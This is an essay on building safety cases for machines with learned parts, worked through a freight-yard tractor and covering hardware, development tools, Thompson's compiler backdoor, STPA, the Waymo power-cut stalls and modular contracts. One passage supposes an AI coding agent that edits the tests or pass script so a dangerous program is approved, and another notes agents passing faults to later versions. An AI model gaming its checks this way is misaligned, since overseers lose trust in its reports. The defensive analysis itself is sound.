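| | Braking figure | Site map | Rules for reversing and alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Report of a brake test, with the date, trailer weight and surface | Name of the surveyor, date and version | The hazard that led to each rule |
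| Validity limits | Dry concrete, the heaviest permitted trailer, tyres above a minimum tread | Until the yard's layout changes, and 90 days at most | This yard only |
| Consistency check | Comparison with the brake manufacturer's figures | Every place has exactly one speed limit, and no lane crosses a wall | A solver looks for situations in which no action is allowed |
| Runtime check | Deceleration in a full-braking test at the start of each shift and when rain begins | Lidar compares the positions of fixed posts with the map | The software reports any situation in which the rules conflict |
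| Response to a failed check | Lower speed limit | Stop and call the yard office | Stop and call the yard office |

The validity limits in the first column would have prevented the accident on wet concrete, because they show nobody had tested the brakes in the rain. The makers could then have set a lower speed for wet weather. At 3.7 metres per second, the tractor stops within 7 metres even at the reduced deceleration, so the guard can still start braking at 8 metres.

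The makers need a threshold for the runtime check. If the tractor has moved half a metre since the last lidar sweep, it has 7.5 metres left to stop. At full speed, that takes a deceleration of at least 2.3 metres per second squared, so a result below 2.3 should trigger the lower limit. Ordinary stops at the docks are too gentle to show how hard the tractor can brake, so the table calls for special tests.

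Bloomfield and Rushby recommend collecting such results across a fleet as safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If one tractor brakes poorly, its tyres are probably worn, but if all of them do, the figure in the safety case is probably wrong.

The parts of the system also have to pass on any gaps or uncertainty in their information. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report the evidence for each statement, how uncertain the statement is, and the time and place for which it is valid, and that the component output "unknown" when its assumptions fail. The same would help with maps. If the tractor's map shows no obstacle beside a lane, it should also indicate to the guard whether a surveyor found the space clear or nobody checked it.

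Zheng and colleagues would let language models draft specifications and look for missing assumptions, but not approve the drafts. People and other tools would check that each draft is consistent, can be satisfied, traces to a requirement and agrees with how the system has behaved.

Runtime checks become part of the trusted base when the claim relies on them, and they can come too late. If a forklift leaks oil on one stretch of a lane, the tractor may still pass its braking test on clean concrete that morning, and the oil may go undetected until the tractor has to stop there. The makers would need to have someone inspect the lanes, or set the tractor's speed as if every lane were slippery.

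## Do hardware, development tools and people have to be covered?

The person who inspects the yard's lanes for oil belongs to the trusted base, because overlooking a patch can make the tractor's safety claim false. The same is true of the chip that runs the guard's program, the compiler that translated it, and the operator in the yard office, since a fault in any of them can leave a worker unprotected even if the guard's source code is correct.

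### The chip under the guard

Ashmore and Sharp (2022) argue in *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content* that nobody can finish assuring a program without considering the hardware it runs on. For example, an engineer can prove how many steps the guard's program takes, but how long they take depends on the chip.

The guard's braking distance of 8 metres leaves a margin of half a metre, which the tractor covers in a tenth of a second at full speed. Suppose the guard and the learned obstacle detector run on two cores of one processor. The cores share a route to memory, so the guard may have to wait while the detector loads camera images. If the guard waits longer than a tenth of a second, the tractor can hit someone even though no program contains an error and no component has broken.

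A shared processor can also lead to common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that should back each other up. Suppose the learned driving system and the guard each fail to stop for a person in one encounter in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both occur together in one encounter in a million. If the processor that runs both also freezes in one encounter in 100,000, the rate of joint failure rises to about eleven in a million, and better software would hardly reduce it.

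The makers can keep a frozen chip from doing harm by fitting springs that apply the brakes and stop the tractor unless the guard's computer sends a pulse every tenth of a second. But this doesn't help if the chip keeps running and produces wrong results. Cosmic rays, one of the outside influences that Ashmore and Sharp list, can flip single bits. If the program stores its braking distance as 800 centimetres, one flipped bit can turn it into 288. The makers would need memory that detects such changes, or a second processor to compare results.

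Modern chips are too complicated for anyone to specify completely. Each program uses only a fraction of a chip's functions, and the chip's behaviour ultimately depends on the physics of its transistors. Ashmore and Sharp therefore propose topics for developers to discuss with the regulator:

- whether the chip's settings are as intended
- whether programs that share the chip can disturb each other
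- how the design copes with outside influences
- whether a safety monitor outside the chip is needed
- how an attacker could interfere with the chip
- what developers might wrongly expect of the chip, for example because its documentation contains mistakes or their own machines differ from the final one.

They found that this list covered every objective in CAST-32A, an aviation paper on multi-core processors, except a summary report. The list sets out what makers should discuss, but not how much evidence is enough.

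If the guard has its own computer, the tractor's makers avoid much of this work. The accelerator that runs the neural networks is then outside the trusted base, unless the safety argument relies on the networks.

### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

In aviation, a development tool needs assurance, called tool qualification, only if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the aviation software standards, explains this rule in its paper *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020).

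The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong. A tool that produces part of the aircraft's software could insert an error, while a testing tool can only fail to detect one. If a program generates source code from diagrams for the most critical software, and nobody reviews that code against the diagrams, the generator must meet 76 objectives. Most tools need to meet only 14, none of which requires evidence of how the tool was developed. An ordinary compiler usually needs no qualification, because the project tests the compiled program.

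The same distinction works for the tractor's tools:

| Tool | What could go wrong | Check on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler for the guard's program | It inserts an error | Tests of the compiled program on the tractor's own processor |
| Training framework | It produces faulty weights | Fair tests of the finished detector |
| Labelling tool for training pictures | It teaches the detector to ignore someone | Fair tests of the finished detector |
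| Labelling tool for test pictures | It hides the detector's misses | People label a random sample again |
| Simulator | It leaves out a difficulty that exists in the yard | Trials with dummies in the yard |

Aviation is stricter about tools that can insert errors than about tools that can only miss them, but this distinction makes less sense for a learned detector. If a testing tool misses a fault in ordinary code, a reviewer may still find it by reading the code. Nobody can review a network's weights like that, so the tests provide most of the evidence. A simulator that draws every pedestrian too clearly could therefore do as much damage as a fault in the training framework. If the makers' claim depends on the detector, they should examine the last two tools in the table most carefully.

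### Thompson's compiler

Testing a compiled program works well against accidental faults in the compiler, but a saboteur can plant a fault that ordinary tests won't trigger. Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture, demonstrated that reading the source code may not reveal it either:

1. He changed a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program.
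2. He made it add both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
3. Once he had a working copy of the altered compiler, he could delete both changes from its source code.

The source code of both programs then looked clean, but each new compiler built with the altered one still contained the changes. According to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), Thompson could have used any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode, where such a fault would be harder to detect.

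*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack using a utility that processes programs after compilation. Makers who examined only their compiler would miss it.

*Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) cites diverse double-compiling, a countermeasure against compromised compilers that David Wheeler published in 2005. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, everything in the suspect compiler comes from its source code, unless somebody has also tampered with the second compiler. The method requires a build process that always gives the same output for the same input. Someone must still read the source code, because the method shows only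 that the compiled compiler matches it.

### When AI writes the code

AI agents now do much of the programming, and makers can also use them to write tests or parts of a safety case. Under the aviation rule, an AI model that writes the guard's program counts as a tool that can insert an error. As with the mathematical proofs checked in Lean, the model can stay outside the trusted base if an independent check would reject every program that breaks the safety claim.

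Tests are a weaker check than a formal proof, especially if the same model generates both the program and the tests. Suppose the lidar sits 1.5 metres behind the tractor's front bumper, and the requirement says to brake when a person is 8 metres ahead. The generated program and tests both measure that distance from the lidar. Every test passes, but the bumper is only 6.5 metres from the person when the guard brakes, and the tractor hits the person at about 1.6 metres per second. A trial with a dummy in the yard would expose the mistake because it doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the requirement.

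McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes comparing code from several independent language models, since disagreements could reveal a planted fault. He presents this as a way to reduce the risk, but if all the models misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, their agreement would be misleading.

The AI agent must also be unable to change the check. If the agent can edit the tests, or the script that decides whether a program passes, it could approve a dangerous program. The agent is then part of the trusted base under the membership test, however good the original tests were.

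A hazard list is harder to check than code. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using language models to support hazard analysis. An engineer can judge whether each hazard on a model's list is real, but this won't reveal hazards that the list omits. If the makers use the list as a second opinion after doing their own analysis, an omission leaves that analysis no worse. If they use it instead of their own analysis, the model becomes part of the trusted base.

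*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) extends Thompson's question to coding agents that build new versions of themselves, where the original source of trust will often no longer be human. If a program has a complete, independently checked proof, it doesn't matter which agent wrote it or how that agent was made. If the program has only been tested, the agent's history matters, because an earlier version of the agent could have passed on a fault that the tests don't trigger.

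### The people outside the machine

Bloomfield and Rushby warn against drawing the system boundary too tightly around the equipment. They expect AI to make this mistake easier to make, because abilities such as using natural language embed a system more deeply in people's work than its makers may realise.

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method of hazard analysis that takes in people and organisations as well as equipment, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if somebody

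- doesn't take it
- takes it
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- takes it for too long or not long enough.

The last step is to look for reasons why an unsafe action might happen. For example, restarting the tractor after a stop is dangerous if a worker is still in front of it. The operator might restart it because a trailer blocks the camera's view, or because the company pays a bonus for each delivery. The first reason calls for better feedback to the operator, and the second makes the company's pay policy a concern for the safety case.

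Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both crashes, a single sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, as its specification required. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise such a fault and counteract it within seconds, but its pilot manuals didn't explain MCAS, and the faulty sensor set off other alarms at the same time. The pilots were therefore part of the trusted base, but Boeing had too little evidence for what it assumed about them. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the crashes on poorly checked safety requirements and add that such failures can also implicate the organisations involved.

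*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux et al., 2023) applies STPA to two systems that use machine learning. The first is modelled on the scores that doctors and pharmacists in many American states use to judge whether a patient may misuse prescription drugs. The stated goal is to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score is designed to reduce the diversion of prescription drugs to illegal use. A doctor who fears a bad rating may refuse to treat a patient in pain, who may then turn to more dangerous drugs. A more accurate score wouldn't remove this hazard.

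The second system suggests matches for police photographs. Jatho and colleagues found 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions, many of them decisions by the developers. In one scenario, the system suggests an innocent person who resembles the one in the photograph, a witness wrongly confirms the match, and the police obtain an arrest warrant. The same resemblance misleads both the system and the witness, so the witness is not an independent check on the system.

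Bloomfield and Rushby write that the analyses found previously unrecognised hazards. Jatho and colleagues make a smaller claim about the drug score, because earlier research had already identified the mismatch between its goal and its target. They argue that STPA revealed the mismatch in its first steps, whereas the earlier work took substantial research. They had no access to the real systems and worked from manuals, patents and published studies. Their results are good evidence that STPA finds hazards outside the model, but they don't show how many it misses.

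### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

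According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

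Two months later, Waymo (2026) said it usually had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each request took half a minute, 70 people would need about 11 minutes to answer 1,500 cars. Such a team might be large enough on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times, but the power cut made them all need it at once, which is another common-cause failure. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. A single event can therefore create the need for remote help and make it harder to get. In Fortune (2025), the vehicle-safety expert Philip Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software.

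Whether the assistants belong to the trusted base depends on the claim. A car that stops and waits for an assistant's answer is unlikely to run into anyone, so slow answers hardly affect a claim about collisions. If the claim is that the cars don't obstruct emergency services, the trusted base includes both the assistants and the managers who decide how many to employ.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars now rely less on assistants to cross safely, and more on their own software and on the information being correct. The company also revised its emergency procedures and staffing. Crowds can still cause similar trouble. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only car park for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED.

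### Do human supervisors catch rare failures?

Makers often name a human supervisor as the last line of defence, but there is little public evidence of how often supervisors of driverless vehicles catch rare failures. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them the longer they watch. Individual accidents, such as the Uber crash in Tempe, where the operator was watching her phone, are consistent with this but don't show how often supervisors miss failures.

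Companies could supply better evidence about their remote assistants. Seven American developers of driverless vehicles answered questions about these assistants for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. All seven refused to disclose how often the assistants step in. They all said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin had followed an assistant's wrong answer. The NTSB records that five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers make this mistake too.

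The tractor's operator may also have too little time to stop it. If the guard fails when somebody is 8 metres ahead, the operator has 0.2 seconds to send the stop command before the tractor moves another metre. Markey's office reports average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds between vehicles and remote staff, so the delay alone could use up that time. The operator can help with problems that develop slowly, such as a load working loose, but the makers shouldn't rely on last-moment rescues in their safety case.

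Even for slow problems, the makers need evidence that the operator will catch them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the operator misses fewer than one in ten, they would have to stage about 30 problems, and the operator would have to catch them all. An operator who knows that a staged problem comes every hour will watch more closely than usual. If the makers stage only one a month to keep the test realistic, the test will take two and a half years.

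### Keeping a wide boundary manageable

Critics can object that a safety case this broad would never be finished. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, analysed a system in which two language-processing models search managers' weekly reports for risks that affect several customers. They identified 13 control structures and 155 ways losses could arise, and proposed more than 100 remedies. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) would widen the analysis further to include the people who own the data, train the model, deploy it and use it.

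The best reply is that a safety case needs to cover each part only as far as a hazard runs through it. Jatho and colleagues found that analysts easily produce long lists of hazards, and had to remind themselves to go into only as much detail as they needed to control them. Applied to the people around the tractor, this gives a fairly short list:

| Person | How he or she could cause a collision | What the safety case must show |
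|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Restarts the tractor while someone is in front of it | The guard blocks a restart while it detects anything in the way |
| Mechanic | Refits the lidar with a slight upward tilt | A test with a low target after every repair detects the tilt |
| Yard manager | Opens a new row of bays without updating the map | The tractor cannot enter the row until its map includes it |
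| Payroll clerk | No route found | Nothing further |

The mechanic's mistake can go unnoticed. If the lidar tilts down by two degrees, its beam hits the ground less than 6 metres ahead and the tractor keeps stopping, so somebody will investigate. If it tilts up by one degree, the beam is about 34 centimetres above the ground at 8 metres and may pass over a person lying there. The tractor still seems to work normally in daily use, so the makers need the test to find the upward tilt. They don't need to assess the mechanic's general competence for this hazard, because the test will detect the tilt whatever caused it.

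This approach shortens the argument more than it shortens the search for hazards, because analysts have to consider a part before they can conclude that no hazard involves it. Testing the language models in Crombie and Byrne's system would not have revealed one of its hazards, which was that managers might leave bad news out of their weekly reports.

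## Can the argument be built from separate modules, some of them bought from others?

For the yard tractor's safety case, the brake supplier has test reports, the team that trained the obstacle detector knows its error rates, and the yard manager knows who walks where. If they all contribute to one long argument, a change to any part may force someone to reread the whole argument. A modular safety case divides the argument into parts with declared boundaries, so that each group can write, check and replace its own part.

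### Shared computers and the cost of change

The aircraft industry wanted modular safety cases because it was moving to shared computers. In integrated modular avionics, many functions run on a common set of processors, and engineers can move a function from one processor to another. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, pointed out that a traditional safety case covers one fixed configuration. Engineers could try to justify every configuration, but ten programs that can each run on any of four processors have about a million possible configurations. If engineers justified only one, they would need a new safety case for every change and would lose the flexibility that made the design attractive.

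Cost was the other reason. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) reported in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, on behalf of a consortium of avionics companies, that the cost of recertifying a changed system depended on the size of the system and, for many changes, approached or exceeded the cost of the first certification. The companies wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead. They also hoped to reuse a proven module in another aircraft if the new setting was compatible with the old one.

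### What a module has to declare

Kelly requires each module to list the claims it supports, the evidence it contains and its context, such as the operating conditions it assumes. The module must also list the claims that still need support from elsewhere, and any claims, evidence or context it takes from another named module.

Two modules fit together if one supports a claim that the other relies on and their evidence and context are consistent. Suppose one module uses tests without a trailer to show that "the brakes stop the tractor in time". It doesn't fit a module that relies on the same claim for a fully loaded tractor, even though the wording matches.

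Engineers often draw safety arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation, as diagrams in which claims, called goals, branch into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. Kelly added symbols for modules and for "away goals", which are claims that one module uses and another supports. For the tractor, the module about collisions could use the claim that the planner cannot disturb the guard, and a module about separation would support that claim.

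An away goal names the module that supports it, so a change to the supporting argument can force an edit in every module that refers to it. Fenn and colleagues therefore preferred to link the two modules through a contract, a short argument that records which claim meets which need and why the match is valid. When the supporting module changes, engineers update the contract and don't have to edit the module that needs the support. The companies first considered recording these matches in tables, but found it hard to fit all the reasons into them.

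The companies tried the method on the mission computer software of a real military aircraft, and wrote the modular case alongside a conventional one. The trial showed that engineers can write a modular case for a full-sized system. It didn't measure any savings from later changes, because the companies were still developing that part of the process. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, describe the method's aim as handling changes in small increments instead of occasional major updates.

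### The lens that nobody promised to clean

For a technical component, a contract states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. The tractor's makers might want the learned planner to brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, so that the guard rarely has to brake hard. At 5 metres per second, with a response time of 0.4 seconds, the tractor then needs

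5 × 0.4 + 25/(2 × 1) = 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 metres.

The tractor moves half a metre between camera pictures, so the planner's contract assumes that the detector reports a person by the time he or she is 15 metres ahead. The makers now collect the contracts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Yard rules | Staff follow them | The tractor works only in daylight, without ice, and with permitted trailers |
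| Brakes | No ice, a permitted trailer | At least 1.25 metres per second squared, within 0.4 seconds |
| Speed cut-off in the guard | Working wheel sensors | At most 5 metres per second |
| Camera | A working power supply | Ten pictures a second |
| Learned detector | Daylight, a clean lens, ten pictures a second | Reports a person standing in the path by 15 metres, with at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter |
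| Learned planner | That report, the speed limit, and braking of at least 1 metre per second squared | Stops short of everyone reported |

The makers derived the limit on misses earlier from their tolerable rate of collisions. The detector's other two assumptions have matching guarantees, but nobody has guaranteed a clean lens. The team that trained the detector included that condition because its test pictures came from clean cameras, and the camera supplier had no reason to mention mud. Each contract is reasonable by itself, and the gap appears only when somebody joins the contracts and checks each assumption for a matching guarantee.

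The tractor can drive into someone even when every module satisfies its contract. *ScenicProver* (2025), which describes a tool for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a contract as an assumption *A* and a guarantee *G*. A run of the system satisfies the contract if *G* holds whenever *A* does (*A* ⇒ *G*). Mud on the lens makes *A* false, so the detector satisfies its contract even if it misses everybody.

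If the lens is muddy in one encounter in 100, and the detector then misses one person in ten, its overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0015,

which is three times the limit. The makers could add a program that looks for a painted mark on the tractor's bonnet in every picture and stops the tractor if the mark is blurred. This program needs a contract too. Mud might cover the part of the lens that faces the lane and leave the mark visible, so its makers would have to test it with lenses that are dirty in different places.

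*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes how to derive the modules of a safety case from such contracts, so that teams can assure their own parts without knowing about the others. Engineers in each field still have to verify that the contracts are complete.

### Calculating what a network has to get right

The tractor's makers could work out the detector's target from one braking formula, but in a system that steers continuously, the effect of an error depends on what happened before it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated the target automatically for an experimental aircraft-taxiing system in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from camera pictures how far the aircraft is from the taxiway's centre line and which way it is pointing,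 and a conventional controller steers. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

The calculation leaves the network out and works as follows:

1. Describe the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states, and allow the network to report anything at all.
2. Mark every state in which the aircraft breaks one of the two rules.
3. Work backwards from those states to find the estimates that make a violation unavoidable.
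4. Forbid those estimates and allow all others.

The result is called the weakest assumption. Let *M* be the controller and aircraft, *P* the two safety rules, and *N* any combination of camera and network. *M* and *N* together satisfy *P* exactly when *N* satisfies the weakest assumption, *A*. Any stricter requirement would reject some networks that are safe in this system.

It can be much more lenient than a requirement to be accurate. The simplest version of the model has three positions and three headings, which gives nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is right of the line and pointing further right, three estimates are safe. One is correct, one wrongly places the aircraft on the line, and one wrongly shows it pointing straight ahead. All three make the controller turn left. The other six lead to a violation.

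The tractor's makers could relax their tests in the same way. If the planner brakes for trailers as it does for people, a detector that misclassifies a worker as a trailer at 15 metres still satisfies this claim.

In the simplest version, the controller and aircraft have 99 states, and the assumption has seven. In the most detailed version, with 303 possible estimates, they have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The calculation for that version took about 82 seconds on a laptop. The network's size doesn't affect the calculation, which doesn't involve analyzing the network.

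So somebody still has to show that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible, and propose a monitor that aborts the operation when the network gives an estimate that the assumption forbids. With this monitor, the modelled aircraft never broke either rule. But the probability that the monitor would have to intervene rose towards 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The safety case would therefore also need a safe way to abort.

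The monitor receives only the network's estimates, since the aircraft has no other measure of its true position. It can still work because the modelled aircraft starts from a known place and each command has one fixed effect, so the commands determine its position. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a slippery patch could put the aircraft somewhere else. The guarantee therefore depends on the model of the aircraft's movement, just as the tractor's guard depends on its braking figure.

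### Guarantees that vary with the conditions

A single failure rate can also be a poor guarantee. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested TaxiNet separately on bright and dark pictures. It estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright ones and 54 per cent of the dark ones. They then calculated how likely the aircraft was to stray too far from the line over two stretches of 20 steps each, if it almost always started on the line and pointing straight:

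| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Error rates from all pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and far too low for one that taxis in the dark.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Jessica Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose contracts with a separate guarantee for each situation, such as a rainy night or a clear day. Each guarantee has an estimated success rate and an uncertainty of 2/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of observations. New evidence updates the guarantee for the situation it came from. If the software estimates an 80 per cent chance that it is raining when the detector misses somebody, it adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for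 dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS on 5,000 simulated cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and its estimates approached the true rates. They then applied it to YOLOv12, an object detector, using BDD100K, a public collection of road pictures. The detector found 65 per cent of the 24,650 people in the test pictures. It found 65 per cent on clear days and 58 per cent on rainy nights, but only five of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall rate does not show this poor result or how few people it is based on.

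These rates count every labelled person in a single picture, including distant and half-hidden ones, so they aren't comparable with the tractor's rate of one miss in 2,000 encounters. But they suggest where the tractor's makers should look first.

Guaranteeing performance separately for each situation takes more data. If the tractor's detector had to meet its limit in each of eight situations, the makers would need 48,000 encounters without a miss instead of 6,000. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that realistic operating conditions could produce far more situations than anyone can test. They tested only one component at a time and leave combining several contracts to future work.

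### Safety assertions that software can combine

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework to automate that joining. The framework stores each result as a machine-readable "formal safety assertion", which names and describes the property and gives the measure, value, conditions and evidence. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model or data file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Rules calculate new assertions when developers combine components, and a program blocks any release that breaks the safety policy.

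Zhao illustrates the framework with one chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The developers merge 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate with 2,000 that are 80 per cent accurate, and the framework calculates

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000)/10,000 = 0.92.

Later, monitoring finds errors in 5 per cent of the chatbot's answers. The policy allows less than 3 per cent, so the framework alerts the engineers. It also restores the previous version because the rate is above 4 per cent. Zhao presents this as a demonstration of the workflow, so it is not evidence that the framework makes real systems safer.

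The rules for combining values need justification too. The 92 per cent is right for a document picked at random, but if most users ask about the new documents, the accuracy they get is closer to 80 per cent. Zhao also suggests a "conservative" rule for two models that vote, which gives the pair the lower of their two robustness scores. If the models withstand 80 and 60 per cent of attacks, the rule gives 60 per cent. But if no attack defeats both models, only 40 per cent of attacks are withstood by both, and 40 is the conservative figure when the vote needs both to be right. A program that applied Zhao's rule automatically would repeat the mistake in every safety case that used it.

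### Hazards that fall between the modules

The main objection to modular safety cases is that components can each work as specified and still be unsafe together. For example, the straps on a trailer might hold a load of steel bars as long as the tractor slows by no more than 1.5 metres per second squared. The planner's contract guarantees at most 1, so an engineer who compares the two figures concludes that the load is secure. But the guard can brake at 2.5, and the bars slide off when it does.

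The engineer matched the assumption to a guarantee but overlooked another part that could violate the assumption. To rely on an assumption about braking, the makers have to check every part that can brake.

To address such problems, Kelly requires a separate argument that the parts are independent. Bate and Kelly (2003) add that designers must plan for this independence from the start. This works well for programs on a shared processor, because a separation mechanism can stop one program from altering another's memory, but it can't stop the guard's braking from affecting the load. The makers therefore still need a hazard analysis of the whole tractor, and the contracts provide a list of assumptions for the analysts to challenge.

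Shared causes are harder to see in a set of contracts. Suppose that one splash from a puddle always covers both the camera lens and the lidar's window:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Guard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Muddy | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Average | 100% | About 1 in 670 | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 10,000 |

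If the makers had only the two average rates from the contracts, they would multiply them and expect both parts to fail in about one encounter in 340,000. The true rate is about 34 times higher.

Contracts that vary with the conditions are a good answer, because the makers can multiply the modules' probabilities under each condition and then average the results. This is valid only if the failures are independent under each condition and the contracts include the relevant conditions, such as mud.

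Watson and colleagues prove a similar rule for stretches of operation that follow one another. If the probability of an error is at most ε in the first stretch and at most ε′ in the second, the probability of an error in either is at most

1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).

The rule holds only if, after a first stretch without an error, the system is in a state for which the second bound was proved. For example, a bound for aircraft that start near the centre line cannot be used if the first stretch can leave the aircraft at the edge.

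Aviation offers some precedent for modules, since the FAA certifies engines and propellers separately. It does not certify software this way, which seems to count against software modules. But Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers expect any aircraft software to have certain qualities whatever its use, such as disciplined coding, thorough testing and version control.

Supporters of modular cases can accept most of this objection. Fenn and colleagues found that modules about physical parts often contain no safety claim, only a claim that the part behaves as stated. Engineers build the argument for safety when they integrate the modules. The FAA's practice is a good reason to reject a module containing the claim that a detector is "safe", but not one containing the claim that it reports people by the time they are 15 metres away in stated conditions.

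### A general-purpose model from a supplier

Suppose the tractor's makers replace their own detector with a supplier's general-purpose AI model that can answer questions about pictures. The supplier can't analyse the hazards in the freight yard because it doesn't know that its model will be used there. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developers of each application must describe the surroundings, find the hazards and validate the safety requirements. The tractor's makers can do this, but they can't examine the model's training data or, in most cases, its weights.

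Barrett and colleagues describe a fictional company that lists the supplied model among the things its safety case relies on but does not assure. This is reasonable if the controls around the model are strong enough. But if the safety claim depends on the model's miss rate, the system's makers need evidence for that rate, including some from the supplier.

| Claim | Who can support it |
|---|---|
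| The model behind this version number will not change | Supplier |
| The published test pictures were not in the training data | Supplier |
| The model performs poorly on dark or blurred pictures | Supplier, from tests for many customers |
| An answer arrives within 0.2 seconds | Supplier, and the makers can measure it |
| The model reports people in this yard by 15 metres | Makers, from their own encounters |
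| A missed person is unlikely to come to harm | Makers, from the guard and the rest of the design |

Response time matters because each extra tenth of a second uses up half a metre, and the planner has no distance to spare. If the model runs in the supplier's data centre, the connection also becomes part of the trusted base.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that the contract for a learned part specify the sensor quality, surroundings and delays it assumes, the outputs it may give, and how it expresses uncertainty. They stress that the contract is not a guarantee by itself. For instance, a supplier might promise that outputs given with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 times in 100, but the makers would have to check this on pictures from their yard.

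Fenn and colleagues want suppliers of ready-made components to deliver a safety-case module with the product, and advise buyers to settle the technical and commercial boundaries early. The makers can ask for these claims in the purchase agreement whatever the law requires of suppliers, though a small tractor company may have little power to insist.

A buyer cannot check some claims, such as the one about training data. Outside assessors might be able to check them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI announced outside assessments in late 2026.

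If their scope allowed it, such assessors could confirm that a supplier had tested the version it sells, kept the test pictures out of training, and reported the bad results along with the good. The makers could cite the assessors' report as evidence for the supplier's claims. The report would not show how often the model misses a dock worker in the yard, because the assessors don't work there either. If the supplier may redact the report, it could remove the condition that matters to the makers. A report on one version also may not apply to the next.

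### What to argue again after an update

Traditional safety cases assume that nobody changes the system after certification without the owner's agreement. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier who updates a model breaks this assumption. The system's makers may not notice the update. They could send the model the same few hundred pictures every morning and compare its outputs with earlier ones, but this would reveal only changes that affect its outputs for those pictures.

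When the makers know about an update, the modules limit how much they have to redo:

| Module | After the update |
|---|---|
| Detector's miss rate | Argue afresh, because the earlier encounters tested a different model |
| Joint failures of the detector and guard | Argue afresh, because the new model may miss different people |
| Lens check | Test again, because the new model may tolerate less blur |
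| Response time and separation | Measure again, especially if the model shares a computer |
| Planner | Keep, if the detector's guarantee and the meaning of its reports are the same |
| Hazard analysis | Review, particularly if the model has new abilities or connections |
| Guard and brakes | Keep, if they share nothing with the model |

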